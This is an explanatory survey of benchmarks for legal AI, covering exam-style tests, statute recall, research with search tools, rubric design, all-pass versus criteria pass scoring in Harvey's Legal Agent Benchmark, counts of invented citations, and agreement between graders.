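GPT-4o-mini scored 49.7% on Bar Exam QA without documents to consult. A model would get about the same score if it could answer a third of the questions and guessed at random among four options on the rest. This estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time. JEC-QA, a 2020 benchmark based on China's national judicial exam, includes questions with several right options. Four options can be combined in 15 ways, so a random guess on these questions is right only about 7% of the time, and a score of 50% would be more impressive than the same score on Bar Exam QA.

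Printed options can also name the legal issue for the model, as the questions in LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks do.

Exam answers can go out of date as well. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) audited 53 legal benchmarks and found that 10 dated every item and 9 recorded which version of a statute the gold answer relied on. JEC-QA does neither. LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law school exams, dates its items but doesn't record the statute version, so its users would have to check whether the law has changed since the exam.

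### Recalling a rule

In LegalBench's rule_qa task, a model has to state a legal rule without answer options to choose from. For the item on class actions, it has to name four requirements: the class is too large for everyone to join the lawsuit individually, its members share questions of law or fact, the representatives' claims are typical of the class, and the representatives will protect its interests. Graders have to decide whether an answer that names only three earns any credit, since it includes most of the rule but doesn't help a client whose case depends on the missing requirement.

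CLaw (2025) tests recall of Chinese statutes. Reciting a statute is harder than paraphrasing it, and small words matter. For example, "the court may order repayment" and "the court shall order repayment" differ by one word but give a judge different powers. CLaw is also one of the nine benchmarks that record the version of the law, which is useful because a model could recite a repealed version word for word.

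NitiBench+, a benchmark of Thai law, uses citations to test how well models remember the law. In one of its settings, a model answers questions from decided cases without being given any documents, and the sections the model cites are compared with those the court relied on. Most commercial models had an F1 score between 0.26 and 0.60, while only 5 of the 20 open models scored above 0.2.

Extra training on Thai or legal text did little to improve recall. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, for example, scored slightly lower than the general model it came from when both answered from memory, but clearly higher when both could search. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to search and to apply the law, rather than the content of the law. Those skills may be more useful for a tool that can look up rules, although a model that has no knowledge of a rule may not search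 for it.

### Essays and reasoned opinions

An essay question supplies the facts, and the model has to find the issues, state the rules and argue for a conclusion. LEXam has both essay questions like this and multiple-choice questions. NitiBench+ takes its facts from court decisions instead of exams, but marks the answers like exam essays, from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric.

Its public leaderboard uses 500 questions from 17 areas of law. Each model answers them from memory, then with a tool that searches the law in force at the time of the case, and finally with the sections that the court applied. These are four of the 33 models:

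| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

DeepSeek's main weakness was recalling the law. Using search raised its score by 2.6 points, and giving it the sections of law the court used raised it no further. Qwen3-8B never used the search tool, and it scored poorly even when given the right law, so better retrieval would not have fixed its low score. When the prompt included the court's sections, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers, depending on the model, and open models did so in 39% to 79%. Since every model had the right law in this setting, the gap comes from how well the models applied it.

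The facts in an essay question are complete, and the model can take them as true. A client's first message rarely meets either condition.

### Advice to the public

In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the test used 252 scenarios, developed with legal-aid experts, about the law of six US states. GPT-5 simulated the person seeking help. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader scored each conversation against an expert rubric.

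The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for referring the person to a specific local service, such as a legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. For 21 of the 23 systems, at least 70% of final responses mentioned a national directory. A tenant in Baltimore with an eviction notice would still have to search the directory for an office that covers Baltimore and takes eviction cases.

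Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, which was below the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact. The overall score doesn't reveal the weakness in referrals, and a good referral could matter more to the tenant than a good explanation of eviction law. The test also can't show whether anyone would have obtained help, since the people in it were simulated.

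Models also often give incomplete answers to questions about immigration. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 expert-written questions covering seven types of user, such as employers and university advisers. The best of 25 models, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the grading criteria on average but gave a complete answer to only 26.3% of the questions. For the most vulnerable users, including people with temporary protection from deportation, no model met more than 63.9% of the criteria.

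Much of the difficulty comes from recent changes in the rules. The models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law and 7.3% of those on policies from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. Many of these policies are in agency memos scattered across several departments, so a model can search the web and still miss them.

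*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces SG-LegalClarify, which uses 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law to test whether models notice when a client has left out something important. On Immigration Bench, models that asked more questions earned credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better.

### Research with search tools

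*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the law as well as explain it. Fifteen practising US lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote the 413 questions, and at least one other lawyer reviewed each one. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time and comes with a gold answer, a list of sources and a rubric. The questions use newly invented facts so that models cannot rely on memory, and AI was used only for light copyediting. If the law might change, the question gives the date as of which the model should answer.

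Models have five tools, which let them search the web, search CourtListener (a free database of court opinions), download web pages, look up passages in documents they have already collected, and submit the answer. The three-hour limit rarely matters, as 95% of runs in the original tests finished within about 50 minutes.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) is a public leaderboard based on 208 private questions. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric and its citations check out. As of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first among 91 models, passing 116 questions (55.77%). Three others passed 115. Of those three, Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06.

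Results differ widely between the eight practice areas. A question can belong to more than one.

| Practice area | Questions | Average over models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
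| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

Each question also has labels for the kind of work it requires. Three labels describe the main task: interpreting a statute, working out how regulations and agency guidance fit together, or finding the controlling legal test and applying precedent. Two more mark extra difficulties. "Temporal validity" means the answer depends on whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed. "Reconciliation" means the model has to combine or choose between several authorities, for example because courts disagree or two bodies of law both apply.

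Vals AI breaks down the scores by label for 14 models, most of them from the first half of 2026. These models averaged 28.4%, compared with about 32% for all 91 models. They did best on regulatory questions (37.8%) and worst on questions that required reconciliation (20.7%), and all 14 scored lower on these than on the rest. Rubric length doesn't explain this, because reconciliation questions in the full set had slightly fewer criteria than the others (9.0 compared with 9.5). The 14 models averaged 27.3% on questions involving temporal validity, close to their overall average.

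To see how much the tools contributed, Drozdov and colleagues also ran 13 models without them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The citation check may explain part of the drop, since a model without search has to give working web addresses from memory. But the model's partial credit also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%, which suggests that it left out more of the law.

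Searching more did not make models more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5% of the questions.

The paper gives no score for lawyers answering the same questions under the same conditions, so it is hard to know how good 55.77% is. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes an earlier study that put 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and a group of lawyers. According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the lawyers averaged 69% and the products 74% to 78%. Those scores combined accuracy, clarity and the authority of the sources, so they are not comparable with the pass rates above.

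### What a complete answer contains

One of the benchmark's public questions concerns a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The hauler chose two trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the hauler for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. The hauler received the purchase contract, including the manufacturer's two-year warranty, before it signed the lease. Four months after delivery, both refrigeration units failed. The manufacturer then went bankrupt, which made its warranty worthless in practice. The payments are unconditional under the lease's terms, but the hauler has stopped paying. The question is whether the hauler may do so and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

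The answer to both parts is no, but a lawyer would need the reasons too. An answer that Vals AI prints in full, probably by Claude Opus 4.8, builds them up roughly as follows:

1. The contract is a "finance lease" under Virginia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code. The finance company did not choose or supply the trailers, it bought them for this lease, and the customer saw the purchase contract before signing.
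2. The customer is a business, so the exception for consumer leases does not apply.
3. The customer accepted the trailers and used them. From then on, the statute makes its promise to pay irrevocable and independent of their condition. The lease says much the same.
4. The finance company gave no warranty of its own, and the warranties that the law normally implies do not cover finance leases.
5. The manufacturer's warranty passes to the customer, which can therefore make a claim in the bankruptcy but will probably recover little.
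6. Fraud or extreme unfairness could be a defence, but nothing in the facts points to either.

The answer ends with advice to keep paying or negotiate. A bare "no" would leave the client unaware that it is in default and could lose the trailers, or that it has a claim against the manufacturer.

The rubric for this question has 12 criteria. Drozdov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the available credit. All three failed, while five other models passed. A lawyer could probably repair Claude Opus 4.8's answer in minutes but would have to research the sources for Kimi K2.6's from scratch.

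### Counting false citations

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). This count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many other filings relied on AI, either without errors or with errors that no court noticed.

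Studies use different denominators to calculate error rates. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten citations each, and 30 of the 1,000 citations are invented. The error rate per citation is 3%, but the share of answers with an invented citation is 5% if the 30 are concentrated in 5 answers and 30% if they are spread over 30.

| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, early Stanford study | Legal queries with a hallucination | 58–82% |
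| Commercial research tools, 2024 | Legal queries with a hallucination | 17–33% |
| Japanese bar exam essays, 2026 | Cited laws that were false | 14.8% |
| Japanese bar exam essays, 2026 | Cited precedents that were false | 66.9% |
| NitiBench+, November 2026, from memory | Cited sections that do not exist | 0–53% |

The first row comes from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, and the second from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The rate in the second row counts false statements about the law as well as bad citations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. Both rows describe systems that are now out of date.

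*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) shows why error rates for statutes and cases should be reported separately. A law graduate checked the authorities cited in the models' essays and found that cases were false more than four times as often as statutes. Prompts that included both legal texts and solved examples reduced the errors for every model.

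The latest figures on invented citations, from NitiBench+, cover only statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none of them, while 53.0% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, did not exist. With the search tool, all 13 commercial models had rates of invented citations at or near zero. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. The Japanese results suggest that a model that doesn't invent statutes could still invent cases.

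Checking whether a citation exists requires a complete database. To build a test of how well models detect false citations, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) collected 27,949 citations from court briefs. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them (10%), mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbering. A simple check against CourtListener would therefore have counted all of these as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) found that such a check, run against a network of citations from court decisions, can catch fabrications but cannot be used to rank models or measure how often they hallucinate. NitiBench+ reduces this problem by using the full Thai statute book and leaving out any citation that cannot be confirmed or ruled out.

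On Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs met every criterion in the rubric but still failed because a web address was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. Even when a link leads to the right case, the case may not support the sentence citing it, so *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests models on individual claims, using recent decisions of New York's highest court.

Misuse of a statute may be hardest to detect when a model cites the right section but relies on the wrong version. In a Thai case decided in 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not include siblings among the heirs, though a 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads today's text will cite the correct section and conclude that the sister should be paid. Akarajaradwong and colleagues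 gave 13 open models the current text instead of the text in force at the time of each case. Where the rule itself had changed, the models' scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10, but their citation F1 changed by only 0.04.

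## Scoring written answers against an expert's

Since a written answer has no single correct wording, a benchmark has to compare a model's text with an expert's without requiring an exact match. Older legal benchmarks mostly count the words the two texts share, while newer ones check the model's text against a rubric.

### Counting shared words

The best-known measures of word overlap are BLEU, from research on machine translation, and ROUGE, from research on summaries. BLEU takes the single words in the model's answer, and its runs of two, three and four words, and measures how many of them also appear in the expert's answer. It also lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the expert's. ROUGE-L, the version that LawBench and LexEval use, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. As an F1 score, it is

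ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared series / (words in the model's answer + words in the expert's answer)

Suppose the question is whether a buyer can end a contract over a late delivery. The expert writes: "The buyer may not terminate the contract because the seller delivered within the grace period." Two models answer as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer may terminate the contract because the seller delivered within the grace period. | No | 0.97 | 0.81 |
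| Since delivery came before the extra time ran out, the purchaser cannot cancel the deal. | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |

The first answer contains all of the expert's 15 words except "not", so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 14 / (14 + 15), or 0.97. A buyer who followed it would breach the contract. The second answer gives the expert's advice but shares only the word "the" with the expert's answer, three times. Its ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (15 + 15), or 0.2, and its BLEU is zero because no two neighbouring words match.

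Hu and colleagues consider these measures insufficient for law because a small difference in wording can change the legal meaning. Some benchmarks instead use BERTScore, which compares words by meaning and would treat "purchaser" and "buyer" as similar. That would raise the second answer's score, but the first still differs from the expert's by only one word. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, compared eight ways of grading written legal answers and found evidence against similarity scores on most of his requirements, including fair grading of defensible answers that differ from the expert's.

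### Writing a rubric

A short rubric for the late delivery could look like this:

| Criterion | Required? | Points | Answer without "not" | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the buyer may not terminate | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains that delivery fell within the grace period | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests checking whether the contract gives compensation for the delay | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
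| Total | | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The rubric ranks the two answers correctly, and the scores show what each one lacks.

To write a rubric, an expert first splits a good answer into points that a grader can check one at a time. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark with 12,337 rubric items, legal experts followed rules that criteria for the same question should not test the same legal point repeatedly or add irrelevant or excessive requirements. Without the first rule, a model could lose points several times for a single mistake.

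Points can also overlap when one step of an argument depends on another. Suppose a model misreads the length of the grace period, concludes that delivery came too late, and then correctly works out what a buyer can do about a late delivery. In German examination law, the later conclusions are called follow-on errors and, as Nagl explains, examiners may not penalise the same error twice. A rubric can apply this rule by scoring each later step against the model's own earlier finding.

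The expert then decides which criteria are required. For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues had lawyers choose criteria that were each necessary for a correct answer and together sufficient for one. This demanding standard rules out any point a good lawyer could leave out and any list of criteria that a wrong answer could meet in full. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. German examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, so a rubric for such a question should list the acceptable alternatives or give credit for the argument instead of the result.

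On Legal Research Bench, each criterion is worth one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. These weights affect only partial credit. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, missing any one of them fails it, regardless of how many points that criterion is worth.

Finally, the expert should test the rubric on sample answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with two "anchors": the official answer to each question, which should earn nearly full marks, and an empty sheet, which should earn nothing. If the official answer loses many marks, the rubric may award marks for something that a correct answer doesn't need. It would also be useful to test a wrong answer that looks right and a correct answer that looks different from the official one, like the two above.

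### Weights, order and penalties in PLawBench

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Chinese legal practice. It has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. In 750 questions the model analyses a case, in 60 it advises a member of the public, and in 40 it drafts a court document for a plaintiff or defendant. The team recruited 39 legal experts, who spent an average of three hours on each question. A second expert reviewed each draft without knowing who had written it, and law professors audited a fifth of the finished questions.

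In the public advice questions, the client leaves out important facts and the model earns points for asking about them. A question whose answer decides the case, such as whether a woman personally signed a loan contract, is worth three points. A question that affects how much someone owes is worth two, and a question about a detail is worth one. The model loses points for bad advice, and it loses all of them if it suggests backdating a contract.

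For case analysis, experts split the answer into a conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. Each step of reasoning is worth ten points, while a key fact or the right statute is worth five. In some questions, the order of the steps matters. One question is whether a furniture design copies AI-generated images. The answer must first establish that copyright protects the images, then address whether the design infringes that copyright. An answer that takes the steps in the wrong order gets no points for reasoning.

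The final score for each question is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

Shi and colleagues give an example of how much a rubric can change a grade. A couple had divorced on paper to get housing benefits but still lived together, and the question was how to divide a lottery prize. A language model grading without a rubric gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80, but the same answer got 49 with the rubric. It earned full marks for the conclusion, half the points for the facts, and only 5 of 20 for the statutes because it had not cited the provision on dividing jointly owned property. This is one example chosen by the team, but it illustrates how a grader without a rubric can miss gaps in a fluent answer with the right conclusion.

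The results show the same weakness on a larger scale. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of 24 models at citing statutes, but it earned 53.6% of the points for statutes, compared with 83.6% of the points for facts. On questions with a fixed order of reasoning, the leading models' reasoning scores fell by roughly 6 to 8%. The scoring rule may partly explain the fall, since it gives no credit for a correct step in the wrong place. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

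The overall ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Shi and colleagues combined the scores for advice, case analysis and drafting in the ratio 2:5:3, which put GPT-5.2 first with 69.7%. They write that the ratio reflects the number of questions, but the three tasks have 60, 750 and 40 questions respectively. Weighting the scores by those numbers would put Claude Opus 4.5 first, by 67.8% to 67.4%. The published ratio gives the 40 drafting questions 30% of the total weight, which is reasonable if drafting matters that much to the user.

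### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

PLawBench grades a single written reply, but lawyers at large firms more often receive a folder of documents and have to return a finished memo. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) to test AI agents, models that use tools over many steps, on this kind of assignment. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced LAB with about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria.

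The instructions average fifty words. In one task, the agent helps with the $458 million purchase of an invented company, Crestview Software Solutions. It must find every contract with a change-of-control provision, which gives the other party certain rights if the company changes owners. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant. The agent must write the deal team and the board a memo that rates each risk and recommends what to do.

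Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents, and the rubric has 57 criteria. Each issue accounts for four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion requires the agent to point out that Crestview's licence from a company called Pinnacle would stop being exclusive after the sale. Others require it to combine information from several documents, for example by adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

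The benchmark has grown since its launch to 1,749 public tasks, including some on contracting for in-house legal teams, and more than 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor's leaderboard page, *Harvey LAB*. An extension called Firm Knowledge, described in *Recursa* (2026), has 250 tasks in which the agent must search 9,288 files from a fictional law firm. These tasks test retrieval as well as writing, and keyword searches are not enough to find the evidence.

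LawNext, a legal technology news site, points out that Harvey sells products of the kind its benchmark tests, and that the tasks reflect Harvey's choices about what counts as good legal work. Because the tasks and rubrics are public, other lawyers can at least examine those choices.

### Criteria pass rates and all-pass rates

LAB's official measure is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. LAB results also include the criteria pass rate, the share of individual criteria that the model meets.

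A criteria pass rate, like COLIEE's retrieval scores, can be pooled or averaged over tasks. If a model meets all 100 criteria on one task but doesn't produce the file for another task with 25 criteria, the pooled rate is 80% and the average is 50%. The choice could matter a lot for LAB, because its public tasks have between 23 and 194 criteria. *RRSI* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, pools the criteria.

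The all-pass rate is usually far lower than either version. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey holds back from the public set. Gemini 4 Argon came first in the 19 November 2026 run. It met 96.3% of the criteria overall, but met every criterion on only 27.08% of the tasks.

A gap is to be expected, because a model has many chances to fail each task. If a task has 60 criteria and a model meets each one with a probability of 96.3%, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all of them is

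0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

Gemini 4 Argon completed more than twice as many tasks as that, which suggests that it misses several criteria on some tasks and none on others.

The figure of 60 is an assumption based on the average for the public tasks at launch (75,000 / 1,250), because Vals AI gives no number for the private ones. If the private tasks had only about 35 criteria each, independent failures would also leave 27% of tasks complete. Uneven rubrics would raise the share of complete tasks too. If half the tasks had 25 criteria and half had 95, the average would still be 60, but independent failures would leave about 21% complete.

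The public tasks, where rubric lengths are known, provide better evidence of clustering. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran several models on all 1,251 tasks. They also tested their own system, Parthenon, which gives a model legal checklists and tools for checking dates, numbers and sources.

| Model and set-up | Criteria pass rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 47 (3.8%) |
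| GPT-5.5 with Parthenon | 89.9% | 137 (11.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 148 (11.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon | 90.2% | 150 (12.0%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Parthenon | 82.0% | 42 (3.4%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 without Parthenon met 82.8% of the criteria and completed 11.8% of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. If the failures were independent, it would have completed only 1.3% of the tasks (0.828²³), even if every task had just 23 criteria, the smallest number in the set.

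The rubrics' design probably explains some of this. An agent that overlooks one of the nine issues in the Crestview task fails between four and nine criteria at once, and an agent that doesn't produce the memo fails all 57. Some tasks are also harder than others.

Because of clustering, the criteria pass rate and the task completion rate can't be calculated from each other. GPT-5.4-mini with Parthenon met almost as many criteria as Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it, but completed fewer than a third as many tasks. Parthenon raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's criteria pass rate by 7.4 points but added only two completed tasks, so most of the improvement must have been on tasks where its answers still had other faults.

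Geng and Liu also sorted the failed criteria by cause. For GPT-5.5 without Parthenon, about 40% of the failures involved missing facts, wrong numbers or wrong dates, and about 10% involved using a legal rule. These shares are rough because a program assigned the causes from the judge's explanations, and a quarter of the failures fitted none of its named categories. They suggest that a lawyer reviewing such a draft should first check its facts and figures against the documents.

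### Judges and versions

In LAB, LLM judges check a document against one criterion at a time. Different organisations use different judges, and some have changed the rules. Harvey published its first scores in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis published *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) in July and has since released a revised test, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

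| Run on private tasks | Judges | Best model | All-pass rate | Criteria pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Several model families, averaged | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
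| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

Scores have clearly risen, but the table can't show by how much, because the tasks, tools and judges also changed. Small differences between models in the same run also mean little. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points, so the order of Vals AI's top five models, which scored between 23% and 27%, could be due to chance.

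Vals AI calculates the share of tasks that each of its two judges passes, then averages the two shares. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.08% therefore corresponds to 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, and one judge may have passed some tasks that the other failed.

A rubric lists what an answer should contain, so an answer can meet every criterion and still include a false statement. In version 1.1 of the benchmark in the last row of the table, Artificial Analysis also compares each document with the source files. It gives no credit for a task if the document contains a "material hallucination", an invention that would mislead the reader on a substantive point.

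The hallucination check seems to affect the ranking. In Vals AI's run, Meta's Wonder Full beat GPT-6.2 Astra 23.3% to 16.3%, but in version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra led 15.0% to 13.1%. Wonder Full still met more of the criteria, but it averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two runs also used different tools and judges, so the hallucination check may not explain the whole reversal.

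### The case for and against all-pass scoring

The main argument for all-pass scoring is that a single omission can make legal advice dangerous. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, because the other two could change the economics of the deal. Suppose a memo on the Crestview purchase overlooks the Pinnacle licence, and five criteria cover that issue. The memo would still meet 52 of 57 criteria, or 91%, but the buyer might pay for exclusive rights that the purchase itself would end.

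A high criteria pass rate is also a poor measure of how much checking remains. If a memo has faults in two of its 60 points, the lawyer doesn't know which two and may have to check all 60. A memo with no faults needs the same check unless the lawyer has reason to trust the agent, such as a high all-pass rate.

The main argument against all-pass scoring is that one bad criterion fails a sound answer. For the current version of the test, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. If the tasks average 60 criteria, those 17 were about 0.2% of the total and could hardly have affected a criteria pass rate. But if each was in a different task, 17 tasks (14%) would have been impossible to pass, and the highest possible all-pass score would have been 86%. If all 17 were in the same task, it would have been 99%. Vals AI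 does not report how they were distributed.

Mistakes in grading have the same effect. Some tasks require a redline, a draft that marks every insertion and deletion. Vals AI found that the program reading the files did not preserve these marks, so the judges couldn't see the changes they were supposed to assess. Even rare errors add up over 60 criteria. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and its errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass all 60 only 55% of the time.

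All-pass scoring also makes every criterion equally important. LAB's criteria include formatting choices and severity ratings as well as deadlines and sums of money. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "medium", but an agent would fail the task if its rating differed from the one in the criterion. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) objects more broadly to pass/fail scoring, because much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts can reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better.

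The all-pass rate also depends on the length of the rubric. An agent with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 42% of tasks with 23 criteria but fewer than 0.1% of tasks with 194. The real difference is smaller because missed criteria cluster in the same tasks, but a longer rubric still tends to lower the all-pass rate for work of the same quality, so all-pass rates from benchmarks with different rubrics are not comparable.

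Weak models are also hard to compare on this measure. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in July, 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. Their criteria pass rates could still show which was closest to being useful and whether a new version had improved.

One compromise is a near-pass rate, which Artificial Analysis now reports alongside the main score. It measures how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria. A sound answer can then count as a near pass despite one flawed criterion, but so can an answer that overlooks a deadline. It might be better for lawyers to mark the criteria an answer must meet to avoid giving dangerous advice, require it to meet all of those, and give partial credit for the rest. Such a rubric would take more work to write, because the lawyers would have to agree on which omissions a client could tolerate.

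It is also unclear how strict LAB's standard is compared with ordinary legal practice, because no controlled test has given lawyers the same tasks. Geng and Liu list human accuracy as 100%, but only because they treat a lawyer's approval as the standard that the benchmark approximates. An associate's first draft of the Crestview memo might also miss some of the 57 criteria, and partners review drafts partly to catch such omissions.

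## Lawyers and models as graders

Rubrics and gold answers come from lawyers, who sometimes disagree. The person or model applying a rubric can also make mistakes. To interpret a score, a reader therefore needs to know how much the graders agree and what they disagree about.

### Why lawyers disagree about an answer

When two lawyers answer the same question differently, one may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the law may be in dispute. Benchmark builders can often find out which by asking both lawyers for their reasons and authorities.

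A lawyer who overlooked a statute will usually change their answer after seeing it. The benchmark's builders should then correct the reference answer and rescore every model. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the October 2025 comparison of lawyers with AI products, graders could depart from a reference answer that had minor errors or was incomplete. This helps prevent correct responses from being marked wrong, but two graders may then apply different standards.

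If the lawyers read the question differently, the builders need to rewrite it. One VLAIR question asked what remedies California law offers when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The question was about securities, and the lawyers scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, partly because some answered as if it were about real estate. The question is fair if it is meant to test whether a model can interpret the way finance lawyers talk, but it should mention securities if it is meant to test knowledge of securities law.

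If both lawyers have good authority for opposite answers, the law is unsettled, and no rewriting will produce a single gold answer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), the professors who wrote the questions labeled each one as having a clear answer, depending on a vague standard, or lacking a clear rule because authority was missing or conflicting. With such labels, a benchmark can report results on settled and unsettled law separately. On unsettled questions, a rubric can accept either answer or require the model to say that the law is unsettled.

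Nagl shows that accepting either result can still leave a scoring problem. Suppose an exam's question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, and B arises only if the answer to A is "yes". A student who defensibly answers "no" never reaches B. Marking that student out of ten penalises a defensible answer, but marking out of four can give full marks for less work.

### Keeping only questions with one right answer

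LegalBench avoids these problems by including only questions with objectively correct answers. A program can then score most of the tasks, and a low score is more likely to result from the model's errors than from disagreement between lawyers. Drozdov and colleagues applied a similar rule to Legal Research Bench, because a pass/fail standard makes little sense if experts disagree about what should pass.

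A benchmark of settled questions leaves out much of what clients pay lawyers for. Drozdov and colleagues list strategy, judgment under uncertainty, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices. Such a benchmark also can't show whether a model recognises an unsettled question. A model that sounds certain about everything loses no points for its certainty on settled law, but it could badly mislead a client whose case depends on an open question.

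### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers each label 100 contract clauses, and each answers "yes" 90 times. They agree on 90 clauses:

| | Lawyer B: yes | Lawyer B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: yes | 85 | 5 |
| Lawyer A: no | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two people who each said "yes" 90% of the time at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the clauses. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the lawyers used:

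κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

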